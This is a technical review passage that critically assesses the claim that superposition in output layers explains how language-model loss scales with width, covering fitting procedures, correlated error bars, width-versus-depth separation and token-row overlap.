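Other choices in the fitting procedure can matter as much as the floor. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined the usual way of fitting the Chinchilla formula, which is to start a local optimizer from many points and keep the best result. On four published datasets, this method's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. In an artificial example, even two curves within 1% of the best fitting error differed by a factor of 75 in the compute they predicted for reaching a certain loss, when extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run. The fitted curve may therefore depend on the starting points and the optimizer settings.

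Part of this problem is easy to avoid for the four-family fit. If we fix α_m, the formula is linear in the other 17 parameters, and ordinary least squares finds their best values exactly. Repeating this for every slope between, say, 0.5 and 1.5 would find the best fit without Adam or a starting point. It would also show how quickly the squared error rises on either side of 0.91, and therefore how tightly the data determine the slope.

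The result could still depend on which sizes the fit includes. *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) fitted the rate at which the best parameter count grows with computation in a mathematical model where the correct exponent is known to be 0.5. The fitted exponent was 0.51 when computation ranged from 10⁶ to 10⁸ operations, and 0.58 when it ranged from 2 × 10⁶ to 5 × 10⁷. Both ranges look reasonable, but the difference of 0.07 is almost twice the uncertainty quoted for the width exponent.

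The open models span only a little over one order of magnitude in width, so the same could happen to them. One could refit the slope without the narrowest models, where the 1/m approximation may fail, and again without the widest, where the floor matters most. A stricter test would be to fit the smaller models and predict the losses of the largest, as *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends for scaling laws in general. Refitting with one family left out at a time would show whether the exponent of 0.91 is common to all four or an average of different slopes.

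### What ± 0.04 measures

Liu and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the ± 0.04. If it is an ordinary standard error, 0.91 is 2.25 standard errors below 1, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.99. If the errors are also normally distributed, a true slope of 1 would produce an estimate at least this far from 1 about one time in 40. Taken at face value, the data would then favour a slope slightly below 1.

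That reading assumes that the measurements are independent, which they are not. A model that has an unusually low loss for its width because its training went well will probably have a low loss on all four datasets. Adding datasets can reduce the error from the choice of test text, but not the error from how developers built and trained each model.

We can estimate how much this matters. Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of the same model on two datasets, and suppose that every model is tested on all four. The true standard error of the shared slope is then

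√(1 + 3ρ)

times the value calculated for independent errors. With ρ = 0.5, an error of 0.04 becomes 0.063, and with ρ = 1 it becomes 0.08. In the second case, the 95% interval runs from 0.75 to 1.07, and 1 is only 1.1 standard errors away. Models within a family also share an architecture, training data and often a recipe for choosing learning rates, so their errors may be correlated with one another as well. This would change the uncertainty further.

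It would be better to resample whole models, keeping each model's four losses together, and refit the slope each time. If the original error bar came from resampling individual losses, or from a formula that treats them as independent, it is probably too small. If Liu and colleagues already accounted for the correlation between a model's losses, it could be about right. Resampling whole families would also account for differences shared by models in the same family, but with only four families, the result would be very rough.

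No such calculation includes systematic errors, which remain however many models one tests. If depth contributes to the slope or the coefficient differs between families, testing more models of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope. The formula itself is another source of systematic error. In their conference slides, Liu and colleagues give a later formula with separate terms for width and depth, in which the width exponent is 0.98.

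A true slope of 0.91 would not refute the superposition account, since the toy model's slopes differ from 1 by about that much. But this flexibility makes the match less informative. If the theory allows slopes from about 0.9 to 1.1, and the measurement is consistent with slopes from about 0.75 to 1.07 after accounting for correlated errors, the data mainly exclude slopes far below 1, such as the value near 0.3 that follows from leaving out rare tokens.

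### Other measurements and published assessments

An independent test would ideally use models of many widths with the same number of layers. Barkeshli and colleagues did something close to this for a different purpose, training two-layer transformers on web text with widths from 64 to 2,048 and a context of 100 tokens. They fitted the loss against parameter count N with a free constant and found an average parameter exponent of 0.354, close to the Chinchilla value.

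These networks all have the same number of layers, so the usual conversion to a width exponent near 1 does not apply. Most of the parameters in the narrower networks are in the vocabulary matrices, which grow only in proportion to width. From the narrowest network to the widest, the parameter count N grows roughly 50- to 60-fold, depending on whether the input and output share a matrix. With an exponent of 0.354 in N, the reducible loss falls about fourfold as width grows 32-fold, which gives an average width exponent of about 0.4. A width exponent of 0.91 would reduce the loss 23-fold.

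This is a serious discrepancy, although it doesn't directly contradict the result for the open models. Two-layer networks may make most of their errors because they can't do the necessary computation, rather than because the token directions overlap. Many of the networks are also much narrower than any of the open models. But if a 1/m law for the output layer alone determined how loss depends on width, it should be easiest to see when depth is constant. The experiment at least shows that a set of networks can have a parameter exponent near 1/3 and a width exponent far below 1.

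The slope also seems to depend on the training method. When Barkeshli and colleagues used maximal update parameterization, which scales initial weights and learning rates with width, the parameter exponent for two- and four-layer networks was about 0.5 instead of 0.35. They call the evidence preliminary, and they also shortened the context to 50 tokens. If the training method changes the exponent, families trained with differently chosen learning rates may not share a slope, and the four-family fit's assumption that they do would need to be tested separately.

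NeurIPS (2025), the machine-learning conference where the superposition paper appeared, named it one of three runners-up for the best paper award. The selection committee praised the carefully designed experiments and wrote that the paper shows superposition to be "the primary mechanism" behind scaling laws. The paper's own abstract makes a weaker claim, proposing that superposition can be a key contributor to loss and later calling it a central driver. The committee did not discuss the offsets, the floor or the error bar in its published remarks.

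Shi and colleagues are more cautious, treating the fitted exponent as a reason to investigate the mechanism further, not as proof of it. They suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when model width or feature statistics change. This would require training new models whose width can vary while their depth, design and training method stay the same.

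## Separating width from depth

The slope of 0.91 in the open model families may include an effect of depth. Two other methods estimate the width exponent (α_m) from the Chinchilla networks. One converts the published parameter exponent (α_N) to α_m, and the other fits separate terms for width, depth and data. Neither needs new training runs, but both depend on network shapes that DeepMind chose for other purposes.

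### Converting a parameter exponent

Liu and colleagues found that the parameter count N of the Chinchilla networks grows with width m as N ∝ m^(2.52 ± 0.03). A loss that falls as 1/N^α_N therefore falls as 1/m^(2.52 α_N). The refitted parameter exponent, α_N = 0.35 ± 0.02, gives a width exponent of 0.35 × 2.52 = 0.88, with a stated uncertainty of 0.06.

The exponent is 2.52 rather than 3 partly because depth grows more slowly than width in these networks. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues later fitted this relation as ℓ ∝ m^0.67, which makes m²ℓ grow as m^2.67. The vocabulary matrices further lower the exponent for the total parameter count. The four open families have a similar average exponent, 2.51, but their wider models come close to N ∝ m³.

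The value of 0.88 contains no new information about width, although it looks like a second confirmation of a width exponent near 1. Any theory that predicts a parameter exponent of 1/3 also predicts a slope of 2.52/3 = 0.84 against width in this family. A theory based on a 12-dimensional data manifold therefore fits the value, as does one based on quanta of knowledge whose frequencies fall with an exponent of 4/3, even though neither involves width.

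A loss that came entirely from depth could also look like an effect of width. If we take N to be proportional to m²ℓ, then N ∝ m^2.52 implies ℓ ∝ m^0.52, and a pure 1/ℓ loss would have a slope of 0.52 against width. The networks' actual depths give a slope of 0.67, which differs from the estimate because the approximation for N ignores the vocabulary matrices. In a family where depth is proportional to width, the slope would be 1. The slope of 0.91 measured in the open families therefore can't rule out depth as the main cause without further evidence.

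The Chinchilla family is more informative here because its depth grows more slowly than its width. A pure 1/m loss would give a parameter exponent of 1/2.52 = 0.40, and a pure 1/ℓ loss would give 0.67/2.52 = 0.27. The refitted exponent of 0.348 is about 2.4 standard errors below the first value and 4 above the second. If both exponents really are 1, a mixture of the two terms fits the data better than either term alone.

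### The best shape for a given parameter count

Liu and colleagues recognized in 2025 that depth was a problem. They wrote the size-limited loss as the sum of a function of width and a function of depth, and argued that the two parts should be similar in a well-designed model. The argument is easiest to follow with the form c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ, where m is width, ℓ is depth, and c_m and c_ℓ are constants.

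Suppose a developer can afford N ≈ 12m²ℓ parameters. Making the network 1% wider means removing about 2% of its layers. The width term then falls by 1% and the depth term rises by 2%. At the best shape these changes cancel, so the width term must be twice the depth term:

c_m/m = 2c_ℓ/ℓ, or m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ)

The best ratio of width to depth is therefore a constant. Substituting ℓ = 2c_ℓm/c_m into the parameter count gives N = 24c_ℓm³/c_m, and the size-limited loss is 1.5 times the width term. Together these give

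c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ = c_N/N^(1/3), with c_N = 3^(4/3) c_m^(2/3) c_ℓ^(1/3)

This is how Liu and Gore explain the Chinchilla parameter exponent. The derivation doesn't work in reverse, however. If the width and depth terms have exponents α_m and α_ℓ, the same calculation gives

1/α_N = 2/α_m + 1/α_ℓ

A parameter exponent of 1/3 follows if the width exponent α_m and the depth exponent α_ℓ both equal 1, but also if α_m = 0.8 and α_ℓ = 2, or if α_m = 1.2 and α_ℓ = 0.75.

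In the general calculation, the size-limited loss at the best shape is a fixed multiple of its width term, whatever the depth exponent. If developers always chose that shape, the slope of this loss against width would be the true width exponent, α_m, and depth would not distort the conversion.

Developers probably don't choose the best ratio of width to depth. Under the 1/m and 1/ℓ terms, getting the ratio wrong by a factor of two raises the size-limited loss by only 5% or 6%, so they have little reason to optimize it. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* describes a fixed ratio as a common strategy that existing theory cannot justify as the best use of computation. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports that the best width grows much faster than the best depth. If developers keep the ratio fixed out of habit while the two exponents differ, the slope against width combines both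 exponents.

### Fitting width, depth and data together

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues tried to separate the terms directly. They took the Chinchilla losses that Besiroglu and colleagues had reconstructed, looked up the width and depth of each network in the original paper, and fitted

L = c_m/m^α_m + c_ℓ/ℓ^α_ℓ + c_D/D^α_D + L₀

to 203 points, with all seven constants free. They obtained α_m = 0.98 ± 0.08, α_ℓ = 1.2 ± 0.3 and α_D = 0.30 ± 0.01, and the formula missed the measured losses by 0.4% on average.

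Such a fit is possible only because width and depth are not perfectly correlated. For example, the Chinchilla study included three networks of width 640, with 10, 13 and 16 layers. Differences like these are small compared with the tenfold range of width, so the depth exponent is very uncertain. The range within two standard errors of the 1.2 estimate is 0.6 to 1.8, which excludes the exponent of 3 expected if layers follow a smooth path, but little else.

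Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues left out the 40 points with the highest losses, mostly from early in training, because these did not lie on the same power laws. They tried different cutoffs and stopped where the standard error of the depth exponent began to rise from its lowest value. This is a reasonable way to find the region where a power law holds, but it also favours data that look like one. Selecting by loss may also bias the fit, because loss is what the formula predicts. Near the cutoff, a small network is kept if its loss happens to be slightly low and dropped if it is slightly high. However, the exponents stayed similar when more points were removed.

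Liu and Gore later filtered nearly the same data differently, removing the 10 points with the fewest training tokens and keeping 235. The table compares the resulting exponents. It also includes a variant in which Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues replaced ℓ with ℓ − 2 because the first and last layers seem to serve separate functions.

| Fit to the Chinchilla data | α_m | α_ℓ | α_D |
|---|---|---|---|
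| Conversion from α_N | 0.88 ± 0.06 | – | – |
| 40 highest losses removed | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| Same points, ℓ − 2 in place of ℓ | 0.96 ± 0.08 | 1.1 ± 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.01 |
| 10 smallest training sets removed | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | 0.34 ± 0.01 |

The four measurements are not independent. The two selection rules share at least 190 or so points, yet switching between them moves the width exponent by 0.11 and the data exponent by four of its standard errors. The choice of points therefore adds an uncertainty to α_m about as large as the quoted one. Replacing ℓ with ℓ − 2 lowers the depth exponent from 1.2 to 1.1, the direction that Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues expected. A loss proportional to 1/(ℓ − 2) has a local exponent in ℓ of 1.33 at 8 layers and 1.04 at 47, so fitting it with a plain power of ℓ would give an exponent above 1. But the shift is well within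 the error of either fit.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues also fitted the formula to a random 80% of the points and predicted the rest, repeating this ten times. The average error was 0.40%, the same as on the points used for fitting, so the formula is clearly not overfitting noise. But most networks contributed several points with different amounts of training, so a random split puts points from the same networks on both sides and doesn't test predictions for new shapes.

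They also refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data. The depth exponent averaged 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02, whereas the main estimate was 1.2 ± 0.3. The standard deviation across resamples should be roughly equal to the standard error, but it is fifteen times smaller. One possible reason is that the optimizer barely moved the exponent from its starting value, because changing it hardly affects the fitting error. Until someone explains the difference, the larger uncertainty is safer to use.

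### Whether the terms simply add

The formula assumes that the losses from width, depth and limited training add together. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues say they did not derive this from first principles. They argue, as Liu does again in the later overview, that imperfect representation may also make the layers' computation or the training harder, but that these cross terms shrink faster than the main ones and should not matter in large, well-trained models. The smallest Chinchilla network, with 8 layers of width 512, may not be large enough for this to hold.

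A law in which width and depth have no separate roles can produce almost the same exponents. If the size-limited loss depends only on the parameter count N and falls as N^(−1/3), then with N ∝ m²ℓ it scales as m^(−2/3) ℓ^(−1/3), a product of width and depth terms rather than a sum. Along the Chinchilla shapes, where ℓ ∝ m^0.67, this loss falls as m^(−0.89).

The additive formula can closely match the product law. If α_m = 0.89 and α_ℓ = 1.33, both of its terms also fall as m^(−0.89) along the same shapes. If the width term also makes up three quarters of the size-limited loss, changing depth at fixed width has nearly the same effect as under the product law. Going from 10 to 16 layers at width 640 reduces the size-limited loss by 14.5% under both formulas. The fitted exponents, α_m = 0.98 ± 0.08 and α_ℓ = 1.2 ± 0.3, are within about one standard error of the values assumed here.

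The joint fit has shown that a formula with a separate 1/m term for width describes networks of ordinary shape very well. A formula in parameter count alone might do nearly as well, so the fit has not shown that width contributes a term of its own. The two formulas' predictions differ only for unusual shapes. Adding layers without limit at a fixed width would eventually remove all the size-limited loss under the parameter-count formula, but only the depth term under the formula with separate width and depth terms.

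In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained models with a much greater variety of shapes. Their 22 main models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80. They trained each one on 350 billion tokens. They set the learning rate to a base rate divided by width times the square root of depth, after testing this rule on very wide and very deep networks. They then fitted the losses with a formula that has separate terms for width, depth, parameter count and training tokens, so it includes the additive law and the parameter-count law as special cases.

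When they fitted an ordinary scaling law in parameters and tokens to only the models of width 512, the best parameter count grew much more slowly with the computing budget than in the full data. If loss depended on parameter count alone, restricting the width should make no difference. But if the width and depth terms add, the extra parameters in these models only add layers, so the width term stays fixed. With a depth exponent of 1 and a data exponent of 1/3, the best parameter count should then grow as the fourth root of computation instead of the square root.

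The direction of the change thus supports separate terms for width and depth, but not conclusively. McLeish and colleagues found that their fitted law also changed with the learning rate, the schedule or the selection of models, and few of the 22 models have a width of 512. The checkpoints are public, so anyone could fit the additive formula and the product law to all of them and compare the errors.

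### Fits with fixed exponents

In June 2026, Liu and Gore went further. They fixed the exponents at their theoretical values (1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for training time or data) and fitted only the coefficients. They applied this method to three model families.

For Pythia, they measured the loss of eight models at 13 points during training and extrapolated each curve to unlimited training, using the one-third time law. They call the result the saturation loss. Then they fitted

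L_sat = c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

to the six largest models and found c_m = 539 ± 52 and c_ℓ = 7.26 ± 1.11. They excluded the two smallest models because limits of architecture did not yet dominate their saturation losses. Three coefficients and six values leave little room for the fit to fail. The extrapolation is also large compared with what it is meant to reveal. With Liu and Gore's average coefficient for data, the training term is still about 0.33 after 300 billion tokens, while the width term of the 12-billion-parameter model is only 0.11.

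Pythia contains two pairs of models that differ in width but not in depth. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, with widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion both have 32 layers, with widths of 2,560 and 4,096. If the loss is the sum of a width term, a depth term and a floor, the last two cancel when we subtract one saturation loss from the other within each pair. The fitted coefficient predicts differences of 0.26 and 0.08, a ratio of 3.3. Under the parameter-count law the ratio would be about 2.8, but an error of 0.015 in the smaller difference would turn one ratio into the other.

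The Chinchilla refit has far more data, with 235 points, from which Liu and Gore obtained c_m = 381 ± 8, c_ℓ = 2.98 ± 0.21 and L₀ = 1.785 ± 0.006. The table shows how large the two terms are at different sizes.

| Network | Width m | Depth ℓ | Width term | Depth term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the Chinchilla study | 512 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Largest trained for the scaling fits | 5,120 | 47 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
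| Chinchilla | 8,192 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Depth accounts for a third of the size-limited loss in the smallest network and nearly half in the largest. An analysis that ignores depth would attribute a substantial part of the loss to the wrong cause, even if its slope were correct.

The width coefficients of Pythia and Chinchilla differ by 40%, about three standard errors. Liu and Gore expect coefficients to vary between families, and the two sets of losses come from different text. But a difference this large casts doubt on the single width coefficient in the earlier fit to four open families.

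Farseer, a family that Li, Zheng and colleagues trained for a 2025 scaling-law study, cannot separate the terms at all. Its depth is exactly proportional to its width. If m/ℓ = r for every model, then

c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ = (c_m + r c_ℓ)/m

and only the sum in brackets affects the loss. With r = 64, a size-limited loss of 1,000/m could come entirely from width, with c_m = 1,000, or entirely from depth, with c_ℓ = 15.6. More models of the same kind would not help. Liu and Gore acknowledge this and use Farseer only to test the N^(−1/3) law. With free exponents, it gave α_N = 0.30 ± 0.01, which they call broadly consistent with 1/3, although it is three standard errors below.

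Fitting with fixed exponents can show that the proposed values are compatible with the data, and it is a good way to estimate coefficients if the exponents are already known, but it cannot show that other exponents would fit worse. Plots of such fits can also look more persuasive than they should. To draw the width part, Liu and Gore subtract the fitted depth term, data term and floor from each loss and compare the remainder with c_m/m. The remainder's distance from that line is the error of the whole fit, so the remainder lies close to the line whenever the whole formula fits well.

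The error bars on the coefficients also assume an exponent of 1. The width coefficient, 381 ± 8, has an error of only 2%, but raising the exponent to 1.06 would require a coefficient 55% larger to give the same width term at m = 1,500. That increase of 0.06 is one standard error in Liu and Gore's free fit, which gives α_m = 0.87 ± 0.06. The free fit is the better evidence about the exponent, and its estimate is about two standard errors below 1.

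Liu and Gore also fitted the N^(−1/3) law directly to the same 235 points. The fit gave a coefficient c_N of 374 ± 2, whereas the best-shape formula predicts 327 ± 4 from the separate width and depth coefficients. This gap could arise without any fault in the formula, because the networks do not all have the best shape, the parameter count includes vocabulary matrices that the derivation leaves out, and the direct fit has a slightly lower floor. Still, the gap is 14%, much larger than the standard errors of about 1%, which measure only how tightly a given formula fits.

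### Varying width at fixed depth

A better experiment would hold depth fixed and vary only width, with each model trained until more training no longer helps. The saturation losses could then be fitted with

L_sat = A + C/m^α_m

where the constant A absorbs both the floor and the depth term. Repeating the series at a second depth would test whether the terms add. If they do, A should change and C should not.

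| Account of the loss | Width exponent at fixed depth | Effect of more depth on C |
|---|---|---|
| Interference plus a separate depth term | 1 | None |
| Averaging over width plus a separate depth term | 1 | None |
| Parameter count alone, as N^(−1/3) | 2/3 | C falls as ℓ^(−1/3) |
| Features left out, one per dimension | α − 1 (α is the frequency exponent) | None |
| Depth alone | 0 | No width term |

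Between widths of 512 and 8,192, the width-dependent loss would fall 16-fold with an exponent of 1 and about 6-fold with an exponent of 2/3. A careful experiment could therefore tell the two exponents apart, but it could not distinguish interference from averaging.

Training models to true saturation is infeasible. With Liu and Gore's Chinchilla coefficients, reducing the training term to a tenth of the width term at m = 4,096 would take about 1.6 quadrillion tokens, more than a thousand times Chinchilla's training set. Researchers would have to extrapolate from several training lengths instead. Training every model on the same number of tokens would also help if the training term is the same at every width, because A would then absorb it, but that equality is also an assumption.

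The choice of learning rate could also distort the measured effect of width. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best learning rates of different layers can shrink at different speeds as a network widens. A single rate for all layers might therefore work well in narrow networks but less well in wide ones, which would flatten the measured slope.

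Their own experiments come close to the required design. They trained transformers with 8 layers and fourteen widths from 128 to 16,384 on web text, and tuned the learning rates extensively. But they were studying learning rates, and they trained each model in the main experiments for 50,000 steps, or about 6.6 billion tokens. That is over 600 tokens per parameter for the narrowest model and about a quarter of a token per parameter for the widest, which has 26.8 billion parameters. A width exponent fitted to these losses would depend heavily on how training time interacts with width.

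*On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) has a smaller series, with 6 layers and widths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096. Every model trained on the same 1.4 billion tokens, which is too few for the largest, at about one per parameter. Three widths are also too few to test for a power law, since a curve with a free constant, coefficient and exponent can pass exactly through any three steadily falling losses that level off.

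Barkeshli and colleagues have already measured one fixed-depth slope, which averages about 0.4 in two-layer networks. It fits the parameter-count law much better than it fits an exponent of 1, because that law predicts a slope between 1/3, when the vocabulary matrices hold most of the parameters, and 2/3, when the layers do. Supporters of the additive formula can reply that it applies only when width and depth are both large, and that cross terms should be largest with two layers. A series of models that vary in width, with depth fixed at 24 or 32 layers, would test that reply.

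## What the output layer of trained models shows about overlap

As well as using the slope as evidence, Liu and colleagues looked for superposition in the output layers of trained models, where some overlap is unavoidable because tokens far outnumber dimensions. For their account to hold, the overlaps must also resemble those in the toy model and cause the loss that a wider model avoids.

### Tokens as features

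To compare a language model with the toy model, Liu and colleagues treat each token in the vocabulary as one feature and its row in the output layer as that feature's direction. The number of features is then the vocabulary size. They applied this mapping to the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families and reported the following:

- No row has a length near zero, although tokens far outnumber dimensions.
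- The mean row length hardly depends on the width of the model.
- The mean squared overlap between rows falls roughly as 1/m.
- Token frequency falls with rank with an exponent close to 1, for every combination of four tokenizers and four text datasets.

The researchers concluded that the models are in strong superposition. To measure the overlaps, they scaled each row of the output layer's weight matrix to length 1 and computed the cosine between the rows for every pair of tokens, which is over a billion pairs for a vocabulary of 50,000. They called the results quite noisy and did not fit a slope to them.

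Most of these results would be the same for an untrained network. Random initial weights give every row a nonzero length, and random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Token frequencies depend only on the text and the tokenizer. Only the row lengths might differ. If the initial weights have the same standard deviation at every width m, row length starts out proportional to √m, so a constant length would have to come from training or from an initialization that depends on width.

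### Row lengths and represented tokens

In the toy model, a row of almost zero length means the network ignores the feature. Row length is a poorer guide in a language model, because training changes every row at every step, even the rows of tokens that never occur in the text. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains that the rows of such tokens all move away from the model's average output vector and so end up pointing in a similar direction. Such a row can be long even though the model has learned nothing about the token except not to predict it.

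A better test is whether the model can produce the token. Shi and colleagues include this requirement in their definition of superposition, under which the directions must overlap and a decoder must be able to recover each feature to a stated accuracy. Land and Bartolo ran a similar test on OLMo 7B, an openly available model. They wrote repetitive prompts that lead a model to give an ordinary token a high probability, and counted a token as a failure if its probability stayed below 1%. Only 191 of 49,575 tokens failed, so the model can predict more than 99% of them with only a few thousand dimensions. Compared with the row lengths, this is much stronger evidence that language models do not simply represent m tokens and ignore the rest.

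The row lengths also matter for the cross-entropy argument, which assumes that the score of the right token does not change with width. Liu and colleagues take the constant row lengths as confirmation of this. But the score also depends on the length of the last internal vector, which they set to 1 in their derivation. In these models, a normalization step gives that vector a length of about the square root of the width, and learned factors then rescale each coordinate. If the learned factors and the row lengths stayed the same, quadrupling the width would double the highest score a token could reach. The learned factors may cancel this growth, but researchers would have to measure the scores to find out.

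### Overlap above the level of chance

Because the Welch bound is so close to the random value, a measured mean squared overlap near 1/m shows that the rows spread out over the available dimensions, but not whether training arranged them that way. Values well above 1/m are more informative, because chance would not produce them.

The output rows of the smallest GPT-2 model overlap more than random vectors would. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), the rows have an average cosine of 0.518 with their mean vector. The average cosine between two rows must then be at least 0.518², or 0.27, and the mean squared overlap at least 0.27², or 0.072. This lower bound is about 55 times the value for random vectors of width 768.

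A shared direction like this one can also hide the 1/m trend. Suppose that every row has a cosine g with one common direction and is otherwise random. The mean squared overlap is then approximately

g⁴ + (1 − g²)²/m

The first term does not depend on width, and it soon dominates as g increases.

| Cosine g with the shared direction | Mean squared overlap, m = 1,000 | Mean squared overlap, m = 4,000 | Slope |
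|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0003 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.0003 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.0025 | 0.0018 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.0631 | 0.0626 | 0.005 |

If the overlaps really fall as 1/m across the four families, the shared component must be weak in most of the models or weaken as they get wider. Its strength can differ greatly between models of similar age. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the token vectors of six recent large models and finds about 60 times as much anisotropy (the tendency of vectors to point in common directions) in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next most anisotropic model. A trend across families could therefore partly reflect differences in how developers trained the models.

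The shared component also has no effect on the loss, because adding the same vector to every row adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) links the shift to Adam, a commonly used optimizer. At each training step, the gradient moves the right token's row towards the internal vector and all the other rows away from it. These movements add up to zero, so plain gradient descent leaves the mean row unchanged. Adam rescales the movements separately for each row, so they may not cancel, and the whole set of rows can drift. The overlap this drift produces is not caused by a shortage of dimensions.

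Tokens that rarely or never occur in training can add more overlap. In Qwen1.5 32B, an earlier model from the Qwen family, Land and Bartolo confirmed 2,450 under-trained tokens in a vocabulary of about 152,000. If all their rows pointed in the same direction, they would add 0.00026 to the mean squared overlap, more than the 0.0002 expected from random directions at width 5,000. But confusing these tokens with one another would hardly affect the loss, because they are almost never the correct next token.

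Liu and colleagues computed their overlaps without subtracting the mean row or leaving out under-trained tokens. The weights are public, so making both corrections would be easy and would show how much of the excess remains.

### Overlap that helps prediction

Some of the remaining overlap is probably useful. After "I like", both "cats" and "dogs" are reasonable, and a model can more easily give both a high probability if their rows point in similar directions. If two tokens were equally likely in every context, giving them identical rows would cause no loss, even though their squared overlap would be 1. Liu and colleagues recognize that language pulls the rows of such tokens closer together, and in their derivation they treat the effect as a small positive constant that depends on the data and not on width.

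Toy models with correlated features also produce overlap of this kind. Elhage and colleagues found that the network gave correlated features perpendicular directions when it had enough room. With less room, it placed them as close together as possible, and with still less, it merged them into one direction that captured most of their joint variation. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress lists of the words present in passages of internet text. The networks arranged words according to how they occurred together, so that words present in the same passage reinforced one another, while the ReLU still removed false signals for absent words. The standard picture, in which all overlap is noise the network must filter out, is therefore incomplete for realistic data.

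In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu addresses this difficulty by pointing out that mean overlap keeps falling as models get wider, with no sign of levelling off, whereas overlap from real similarity between tokens should not disappear. Liu infers that the error from interference is significant compared with the signal from correlation, or that the number of necessary features is much larger than current widths.

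Averaging over all pairs can hide strong similarities, which weakens the inference. If each of 50,000 tokens has 20 close relatives, with a cosine of 0.5 to each, the relatives add only 0.0001 to the mean squared overlap, while random overlap adds 0.00025 at width 4,000. The average would still fall by a factor of about 3 between widths of 1,000 and 4,000, compared with 4 for random directions alone. That difference would be hard to see with noisy data and no fitted slope. Yet the 20 relatives are probably the tokens the model is most likely to confuse with the right one.

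The loss depends much more on some pairs of tokens than on others. When the scores change slightly, the resulting change in the prediction is approximately

½ Σ p_i p_j (d_i − d_j)², summed over all pairs of tokens

where p_i is the probability of token i and d_i is the change in its score. A pair counts only if both tokens are plausible. After "She poured the milk into the", the difference between "cup" and "glass" matters, while the difference between two absurd continuations has almost no effect. Nearly all of the billion pairs in a vocabulary belong to the second kind in any given context.

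Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, changed the last internal vector of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, with up to 8 billion parameters, along the 5% of directions that the output layer amplifies least. These changes moved the scores less than random changes of the same length when every token counted equally, but their average effect on the predictions and the loss was several times that of the random changes. This seems to be because these directions carry a large share of the difference between the model's leading candidates for the next token.

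Xu did not study overlap between rows, but the result shows that an average over the whole vocabulary can be misleading. The mean squared overlap weights every pair equally, so it could follow 1/m even if the overlaps between competing tokens changed at a different rate. The result also complicates the rival theory based on the rank of the output scores, because that theory's simple slope depends on cross-entropy weighting strong and weak patterns equally.

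### Features besides tokens

Tokens are unlikely to be the only features. *Emergent phases of superposition* notes that researchers have used dictionary-learning methods, such as sparse autoencoders, to extract millions of feature directions from the hidden layers of language models. The four families have vocabularies of only roughly 50,000 to 150,000 tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct an internal vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

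These millions of directions make it likely that features outnumber tokens, but they are not a reliable count of features, because researchers choose the number of directions in advance. Shi and colleagues warn that a sparse autoencoder can split one feature of the network into several directions. They also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score nearly as well on several evaluations as fully trained ones. Liu says that the number of necessary features in a language model cannot yet be estimated.

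The predicted slope depends more on the frequencies of features than on their number, and the measured exponent near 1 applies only to tokens, mainly the common ones. Liu and colleagues counted one million tokens for each combination of tokenizer and dataset, then fitted a line to points spaced evenly in the logarithm of rank. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 43% of the points would come from the 100 most frequent. If the exponent were exactly 1, the token at rank 10,000 would appear about nine times in the sample and the rarest less than twice. The measurement is precise enough to place tokens in the range of fairly flat frequencies, but it is less precise for calculating the slope when a model leaves out rare tokens, because that slope depends entirely on frequencies beyond rank m.

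Interference can also arise inside the layers, where the network computes new features from overlapping old ones. Shi and colleagues review a theoretical result that, in a random layer of ReLU neurons, a suitable linear readout can tell whether any two given features are both present, with an error that falls roughly as one over the square root of the layer's width. The squared error then falls roughly as 1/width, so a slope of 1 could come from interference during computation even if overlap in the output layer did no harm. The result doesn't show that trained networks compute in this way, and Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature that can be read from it.

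For these reasons, Shi and colleagues seem right in their September 2026 assessment that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output layer but "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network".

An earlier experiment suggests that the main cause may indeed be something else, at least in wide models. In *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024), researchers froze several language models and trained new output layers of limited rank on their internal vectors, using about 150 million tokens. Performance dropped noticeably only when the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size.

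Limiting the rank to r confines all token rows to r dimensions, so their mean squared overlap cannot be much below 1/r. In a model of width 4,096, a rank of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum overlap about fourfold. If the whole width term in Liu and Gore's Chinchilla fit, 381/m, came from overlap in the output layer, reducing the effective width from 4,096 to 1,000 should raise the loss by 0.29, which would multiply perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 1.33. An increase that large should have been noticeable well before the rank reached 1,000.

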